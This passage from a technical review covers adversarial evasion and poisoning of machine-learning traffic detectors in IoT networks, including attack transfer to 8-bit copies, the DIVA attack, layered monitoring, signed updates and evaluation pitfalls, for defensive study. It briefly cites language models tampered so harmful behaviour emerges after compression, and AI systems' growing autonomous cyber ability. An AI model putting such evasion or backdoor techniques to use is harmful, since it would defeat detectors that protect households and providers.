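A transfer efficiency of 1 means that adversarial inputs made on one model work as well on the other as inputs made directly on it. In one network, inputs made on the 8-bit copy cut its accuracy from 57.42% to 22.57%, and inputs made on the full model cut it to 22.78%. The transfer efficiency from the full model to the copy is the ratio of the two drops, 34.64 / 34.85 = 0.994. In the other direction, it was 0.997. An attacker who had read the copy from a device could therefore have attacked the full model almost as effectively as someone with access to the full model itself.

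Removing half the network's weights lowered the transfer efficiency only to 0.963 for attacks from the full model on the smaller one, and to 0.928 for attacks in the other direction. For a second type of network, it was about 0.90 in both directions. Neither form of compression made the models much harder to attack directly. Rehman and Shafique simulated the 8-bit arithmetic for these tests, but a real edge board matched the simulation on 95% to 98% of inputs.

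In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result on small images. They queried a model 50,000 times and trained a substitute on its outputs. They estimate the queries would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours on their microcontrollers. Images designed to fool the substitute cut the 8-bit model's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0% and the full model's from 84.8% to 40.2%. The paper lists separate substitutes for the two versions, so it isn't clear whether the same images produced both figures.

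A direct attack can give the false impression that the copies have different weaknesses. Huckelberry and colleagues cite an earlier test in which one attack lowered the full model's accuracy by 63.6 percentage points but didn't lower the 8-bit model's at all. This attack estimates the gradient from small changes to the input, and rounding can hide their effect. Crafting the attack on a substitute model without rounding avoids this problem. A provider that tested each layer only with the direct attack might wrongly conclude that the gateway's copy would catch what the cloud model missed.

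*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that one adversarial patch attack on an image classifier succeeded 91.8% of the time against the 32-bit version and 62.1% of the time against the 8-bit version.

An attacker can also exploit the small differences between the copies. Suppose a detector multiplies an input of 100 by a weight of 0.3729 and raises an alarm above 37.1. The full model gets 37.29 and raises the alarm, but an 8-bit copy that stores the weight as 0.37 gets 37.00 and does not. *A Tale of Two Models* (2022) introduced DIVA, an attack that searches for inputs on which the two versions disagree. Compared with projected gradient descent, DIVA was 1.7% to 3.6% less effective against the compressed model but 1.9 to 4.2 times as likely to go undetected by the original. A provider that investigates a missed attack by running the input through the original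 model would get the correct answer and might find nothing wrong.

Given these results, the overlap between a cloud traffic detector and its 8-bit gateway copy is probably high, but nobody appears to have measured it. Altered traffic must also obey network protocols, which could change the result.

### Detectors that examine different data

Few experiments test IoT monitors at several layers together. *Hybrid Hierarchical Runtime Verification for Edge-IoT Security* (Kekatos, Chintri and colleagues, 2026) does so with 15 simulated devices, ten of them attackers. The system uses written rules instead of learned models, so the experiment shows what different data can add but not how the errors of learned detectors overlap.

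The device layer classifies single events, and the gateway counts each device's events over a few seconds. The cloud combines alerts from all devices over periods of up to an hour. For example, the gateway raises an alert when a device sends three oversized messages (buffer overflows) within 30 seconds, and the cloud reports a coordinated attack when at least three devices have raised such alerts within 30 seconds.

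Kekatos and colleagues prove that a rule limited to one device's events can't detect this coordinated pattern. If two devices each cause an overflow, each device's record looks the same whether or not the other took part, so no rule applied to the records separately can distinguish the two cases. A gateway that tracked all its devices together could run a rule that covers them all. *Hierarchical Security Monitoring for Edge-IoT* (2026) places such a rule at the gateway and argues that an attacker who disables one device's monitor can't hide a pattern that spans several devices.

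The same idea applies to the hypothetical gateway detector, which misses a flood of 30 packets a second. If 1,000 cameras in different homes each send 30 packets a second to one victim, every gateway lets the traffic through. A cloud detector that adds up traffic by destination would count 30,000 packets a second.

If the cloud receives only what the gateway reports, its detection still depends on the gateway's. Under Kekatos and colleagues' rules, a device that sends no more than two oversized messages in any 30 seconds triggers no overflow alert. Twenty devices could do this at once, and the cloud's coordination rule would have no alerts to count. Forwarding individual events to the cloud would fix this but use more bandwidth.

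In another scenario, a hijacked device sends a malicious request and then goes silent. A monitor that runs only when events arrive can't detect this silence if the whole network is quiet, so the cloud also runs a timer that reports a device after five seconds of silence. The rules took an average of about 57 microseconds per event at the device layer and 710 at the gateway, and a cloud alert took around 1.7 seconds from start to finish.

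Choosing different features from the same flow record for each layer's detector may do little to stop attacks from transferring. Two of North and colleagues' detectors had mostly different top-20 features, yet attacks transferred from one to the other at a rate of 99.8%. Both detectors used the full feature set, so the test doesn't show what would happen if each layer had entirely separate measurements.

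### Signed updates

To sign an update, the provider computes a short digest of the model file and encodes it with a secret key. The gateway checks this signature with the matching public key before it installs the model. Changing even one weight changes the digest, so the check fails. This stops an attacker from replacing the model between the cloud and the gateway, and between the gateway and a device if the device also checks the signature.

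Like secure boot, a signature can't stop the poisoned detector in the camera case, because the provider itself signs that model. An attacker could also resend an old, properly signed model with a known weakness. Gateways can reject any model with a version number lower than the current one, but then a provider that wants to return to an earlier model must sign it again under a new number.

The provider should test and sign the same compressed file that the gateway will run. *All-in-One* (2026) describes tampered language models whose harmful behaviour appears mostly after compression, so passing tests on the full model doesn't guarantee that the compressed copy is safe. This result for language models doesn't show how easily an attacker could do the same to a traffic detector.

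Small devices may also lose power during an update. For devices without batteries, Raghuwanshi and colleagues discuss saved checkpoints and a fault-tolerant bootloader (the program that starts the device's software). These help the device recover from an interruption, but it still needs a signature check to verify that the recovered model is genuine.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the provider sends the new model to a small group of gateways before the rest. With 10,000 gateways and a group of 100, a bad model initially affects 1% of customers. The provider should choose a new random group for each release, or an attacker could learn which homes to avoid.

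Suppose the new model misses a type of attack that reaches 1% of homes each week. In a one-week trial, the chance that it reaches at least one of the 100 homes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With only ten homes, the chance is about 10%. Even if the attack reaches a home in the trial, the provider needs the old model or another detector running alongside the new one to notice the miss.

A trial before full release won't reveal a backdoor if the attacker sends no packets of the length that triggers it until the model has reached every gateway.

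### Tracing an attack back

In Kekatos and colleagues' system, each incident report from the cloud layer links to the gateway alerts and device events behind it. A provider could keep a similar chain for each model version, linking it to the records used to train it, the model it came from, its compression settings and the gateways that installed it.

In the camera case, the provider might discover the hijacked cameras two months after their first upload. With weekly retraining, about eight versions of the detector could have been trained on their records. The provider could use the chain to identify those versions and the homes that still run them, including homes whose gateways were offline during later updates. Without the chain, it would have to treat every version and every customer's home as possibly affected.

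An attacker who can edit these records can hide the connection. Kekatos and colleagues account for an attacker who controls device monitors, but not for monitoring software corrupted in the supply chain or for altered gateway timestamps. A hijacked gateway could therefore attach a false history to the data it sends up, and the cloud could detect this only with separate evidence, such as signatures made by the cameras.

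## How the attacks are tested and how far the results can be trusted

Most results for traffic detectors come from a few public datasets that researchers recorded in laboratories. Sharing datasets makes studies easier to compare, but it also gives many detectors the same flaws.

### What the datasets contain

TON_IoT comes from the Cyber Range and IoT Labs at UNSW Canberra in Australia. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* describes a network that included virtual machines and other hosts running Windows, Linux and Kali, a version of Linux for security testing. The laboratory recorded normal events alongside attacks, such as floods and ransomware aimed at web applications, IoT gateways and computers. Many of the IoT devices, including a fridge, a garage door and a thermostat, were simulated by programs that generated readings.

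Edge-IIoTset, from 2022, uses physical sensors for temperature, humidity, water level, heart rate and flames, and covers 14 attacks. CICIoT2023 has 105 devices, including cameras, smart speakers and plugs, and researchers launched 33 kinds of attack on them from other IoT devices.

The researchers who built these datasets carried out the attacks themselves. They knew which machine was attacking and when, so they could label the traffic without asking analysts to judge each record. This takes little work and is mostly reliable, although a harmless packet sent during an attack can be labeled as part of it. A provider can't label its customers' traffic this way because it doesn't know when real attacks start.

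None of the datasets covers a year in a household, with its guests, holidays, new appliances and software updates. The attackers follow a script and don't change tactics when a detector catches them. Attacks are also far more common in the datasets than in real traffic. In the ten-site federated test on Edge-IIoTset, they made up 14% to 95% of flows, depending on the site, whereas a real provider might see one malicious flow in ten thousand. A detector can therefore have high precision on such data and still send a SOC too many false alarms in deployment.

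A dataset's size can mislead too. BoT-IoT, also from UNSW Canberra, has 72 million records, but a flooding attack produces huge numbers of almost identical records. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* used only just over 24,000 records for the attacker and as many for the defender.

Some dataset records are wrong. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2023) found thousands of numbers stored as text in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a dataset of general network traffic. For one measurement of packet length, four records out of millions had values near 6,000, while all the others were below about 1,500. Such outliers can distort an attack's budget. If a study lets the attacker change each feature by 5% of its range, the attacker can change this length by 300 bytes when the outliers are included and by 75 bytes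 when they are removed.

### Time windows that overlap

Data leakage occurs when information from the test set gets into the training set. Xu and Li warn that a random split can put nearly identical flows or time windows in both sets.

Take a scanner that sends ten probes a second past a detector with 60-second windows. Each row of data describes one probe and summarises the 600 probes of the past minute. The row for the next probe summarises 599 of the same 600. If a random split puts 70% of the rows in the training set, the chance that a test row has at least one of its two immediate neighbours there is:

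1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91%

A model that had only memorised its training rows could label a test row correctly by copying the label of a neighbouring training row. It would score well on the test without having learned anything that helps against a different scan.

North and colleagues report this problem in their own experiment. They calculated each window from past traffic only, but they split the rows at random afterwards, so they treat their offline scores as an upper limit. The MLP had an offline F1 score of 0.990 for scans and caught 91.1% of the live scan. XGBoost had an offline F1 score of 1.000 and caught 99.8%. F1 and the detection rate measure different things, and the live scan came from a different network, so the MLP's lower live result may not be due to leakage.

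Splitting the data by time, with a gap of at least 60 seconds between the training and test periods, would remove the overlap between the two sets. North and colleagues avoided a grouped split because each type of attack in TON_IoT occurs in a continuous block, so some types might have been missing from one of the sets. Researchers could instead split every block into an earlier and a later part and drop the minute between them. Both parts would still come from the same tools on the same network, so the test would be weak evidence about future attacks. Xu and Li also recommend testing across devices, periods and datasets.

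### Assumptions that decide the result

Tests whose altered flow records break the rules of network traffic exaggerate the danger. Other assumptions can exaggerate it too, or hide it.

Most studies attack a detector that never changes. elShehaby and Matrawy instead retrained three detectors daily on a random sample of all the traffic so far. They gave the attacker full access to the models' gradients on one day, and the attacker used those gradients against the models of that day and the next two. Accuracy fell sharply on the first day. After one retraining, all three detectors were back above 90%, even though the new training data contained no adversarial examples.

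Daily retraining may protect a real gateway less well than it did in this experiment, where the attacker kept using old gradients instead of updating the attack. The dataset also contains different attacks on different days, so the models may have changed more overnight than a detector that sees the same household every day would. Changing the model does not reliably stop an attack either, since in some cases the port scanner on the Raspberry Pi evaded a completely different model almost every time.

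A second assumption is that the attacker learns the detector's verdict after every attempt, but a gateway seldom reveals it. elShehaby and Matrawy add that an attacker who had broken in far enough to read the detector's output could try changes until one worked, without using gradients. An outsider might infer the verdict from response times or dropped packets, but both also vary with network load.

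Even when a service answers an attacker's queries, the attack may work less well than published results suggest. Several studies of image classifiers report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested such attacks directly on commercial cloud services and found them less effective, which it attributes to common mistakes in the earlier tests.

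Finally, a success rate means little if the altered attack no longer works. elShehaby and Matrawy point out that even studies that alter real packets have seldom checked this. A better measure would be:

useful success = attempts that evade the detector and still do their job / all attempts

In one run, nearly all of the port scanner's probes evaded the detector, but 72% could not reveal open ports, so its useful success rate was at most 28%. Across the 32,500 probes for which North and colleagues logged responses, only 18% were of the type that could not reveal open ports, and the other four types did appear to distinguish open ports from closed ones.

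### A ladder of evidence

At the lowest of four levels of evidence, a researcher alters a table of features or labels and gives it to the model. At the second, the system processes recorded or simulated traffic or logs and has to compute the features itself. The third is a live test on real hardware or a working service, and the fourth is a field incident, in which someone attacks a model that others rely on. The table shows the level of one central study for each of the six places where models run.

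| Place | Study | Rung | Main open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Hommes and colleagues | Live test on a microcontroller | How the altered model gets into the product |
| Gateway | North and colleagues | Live test on a Raspberry Pi | Whether an attacker would learn the verdicts |
| Smart-home hub | Nassi and colleagues | Live test on Google's assistants | How often the attack works |
| Fog node | Aljumaily and colleagues | Altered dataset and model updates, simulated sites | Whether an attacker could control enough sites |
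| Cloud detector | Wulnye and colleagues | Altered dataset | How the false records get past the provider's checks |
| SOC | Canale | Simulated logs | Whether the results hold in a real company |

The fog and cloud studies test attacks at the least realistic level, partly because a realistic test would need many sites or a provider's cooperation. Most of the 16 studies that Harbi and colleagues reviewed in 2024 also used public datasets, and the review lists real-world testing as future work.

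A test on a higher rung uses more realistic inputs but may still give the attacker unrealistic access. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* is on the lowest rung because it altered flow records, yet its attacker never saw the defender's verdicts. The Raspberry Pi test is on a higher rung because its attacker sent real packets, but that attacker saw every verdict.

Canale's detectors did well on simulated logs but poorly on real ones. The simulator recorded activity on every layer of the company and kept all the tables that link people to devices, so Canale describes the simulated results as best cases. He also ran the detectors on 58 days of real authentication logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which contained 1.05 billion events and known activity by a red team (security staff who play the attacker). With a limit of ten false alerts a day, the detectors found the red team only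 once.

### Looking for field incidents

No attack on a deployed IoT model appears to be on public record for any of the six places in the table.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also carried out the phishing-detector study mentioned in the first section. The vast majority of the pages the detector was uncertain about were unlike anything in its training data, and the evasion tricks the researchers found had been known for decades.

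MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, separates real incidents from exercises by researchers. One of its incidents is close to an IoT case, although the devices were phones. Two people in China hijacked the phones' camera feed and sent videos made from other people's photographs to a tax office's face-recognition service, as part of a fraud worth about $77 million. They did not need to know the model's parameters. Under the rule used here, this would be an attack on the cloud layer that entered through a device.

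Cameras and routers are often hijacked, but this is not evidence of attacks on models. The Mirai botnet of 2016 spread by trying factory passwords, which works whether or not a network uses a detection model. Even when a botnet slows its scanning, its operator may only be trying to stay under a fixed rate limit. To show that the operator had attacked a model, an investigator would need evidence such as the detector's scores before and after the change, or a tool on the operator's server that tests traffic against a copy of the detector.

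Such evidence is hard to get because a fooled detector raises no alert, and a household gateway probably keeps no record of the packets it passed. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove that attackers never compute gradients, and they call for better forensic methods.

### Would a real attacker bother?

Sceptics argue that attackers have easier routes. If a camera still has its factory password or a known, unpatched flaw, and no detector checks its traffic, the attacker gains nothing from evasion. Apruzzese and colleagues add that a model is usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detector, for example, has four layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers stop attacks that need many attempts, and attackers see the result only after a delay, so they may not know what caused it.

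The number of queries is also a poor measure of the money and work an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 competition in which teams tried to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing pages. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's work.

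elShehaby and Matrawy looked for evasion attacks on network detectors that would be practical for an outsider, and discuss three published since 2022. One adds between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets, one infers the detector's reactions from signals such as response times, and one trains a surrogate on captured traffic. All three have drawbacks. The random padding can make an attack easier to detect, the indirect signals are unreliable, and the surrogate attack assumes access to half of the defender's training data. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) is also sceptical about gradients, but it considers blind changes the most practical kind of attack because they require no queries or knowledge of the model.

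Evasion is worth taking seriously even when the attacker has no gradients, because the simpler of the two learning programs in the Raspberry Pi experiment succeeded without them. Learning need not take long, since 10,000 probes take a little over an hour and a half at a delay of 0.58 seconds, which the neural-network version settled on against two of the detectors. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a similar option for malware, in which the attacker replaces the gradient step with random changes and keeps the best one each time. The gradient shows which bytes matter, so an attacker without it would probably need more attempts.

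Attacks may also come to require less human expertise. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of Sophos AI, a security company's research group, who thinks the optimisation takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks without an obvious common mark. AI systems that can do this engineering would reduce that effort, which is the obstacle sceptics emphasise. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a May 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, covers AI systems' growing ability to do cyber work on their own. It did not measure evasion of IoT detectors, so it is an inference that this general ability would extend to evading a particular gateway.

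The sceptics are probably right about most homes today, where a new password and prompt updates improve security more than a hardened detector does. Their argument is weaker for a provider that has already fixed the easily exploited weaknesses and whose gateways automatically block suspicious traffic. An attacker then has a reason to evade the detector and can learn how to do so from which traffic is blocked.

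### What a test should report

Two studies may report the same success rate for attacks that pose very different dangers. The table lists what a reader needs to know to compare the studies, with the Raspberry Pi experiment as an example.

| Item | In the experiment by North and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Layer | Device, since the Pi checked only its own traffic, although the models do a gateway detector's job |
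| Entry point | Probes sent to the Pi over the network |
| Access | None, 20 or all 154 features, plus the verdict on every probe, but no model parameters |
| Queries | 10,000 probes in each training run |
| Preserved function | Responses logged in the transfer tests and some repeat runs only |
| Clean performance | 91.1% to 99.8% of an ordinary scan caught, with no false-alarm rate for live traffic |
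| Latency | 10.7 to 24.4 flows a second |
| Memory | Model files of 52.8 KB to 14.5 MB, with no figure for working memory |
| Adaptive attacker | Yes, but the detectors had no added defence to adapt to |

The missing false-alarm rate matters because a detector that flags nearly everything would catch nearly every scan. Latency and memory figures should come from the machine that would run the model. Xu and Li also ask for throughput and worst-case delay under heavy load, since an attack may cause that load.

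A study that tests a defence should measure how often attacks succeed against the whole system. Suppose an attacker sends 100 altered flows to a classifier protected by a separate detector of adversarial inputs. If 60 fool the classifier and the detector rejects 45 of those, 15 attacks succeed. The study should report this 15% success rate, because the 60% rate excludes the detector and the detector's 75% rejection rate covers only part of the defence. It should also report the share of normal flows that the detector wrongly rejected.

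The attacker should then try again, knowing the detector, its threshold and the system's response. Xu and Li recommend choosing the threshold beforehand on separate data, because a researcher who adjusts it after seeing the test results can make almost any detector look better. They also recommend using different attacks for tuning and testing, and reporting success rates at several query limits. A defence that holds for 100 queries but fails after 10,000 may be good enough for a gateway that blocks a sender after the first few alerts, but it would be a poor choice for a cloud service that answers anyone with an account.
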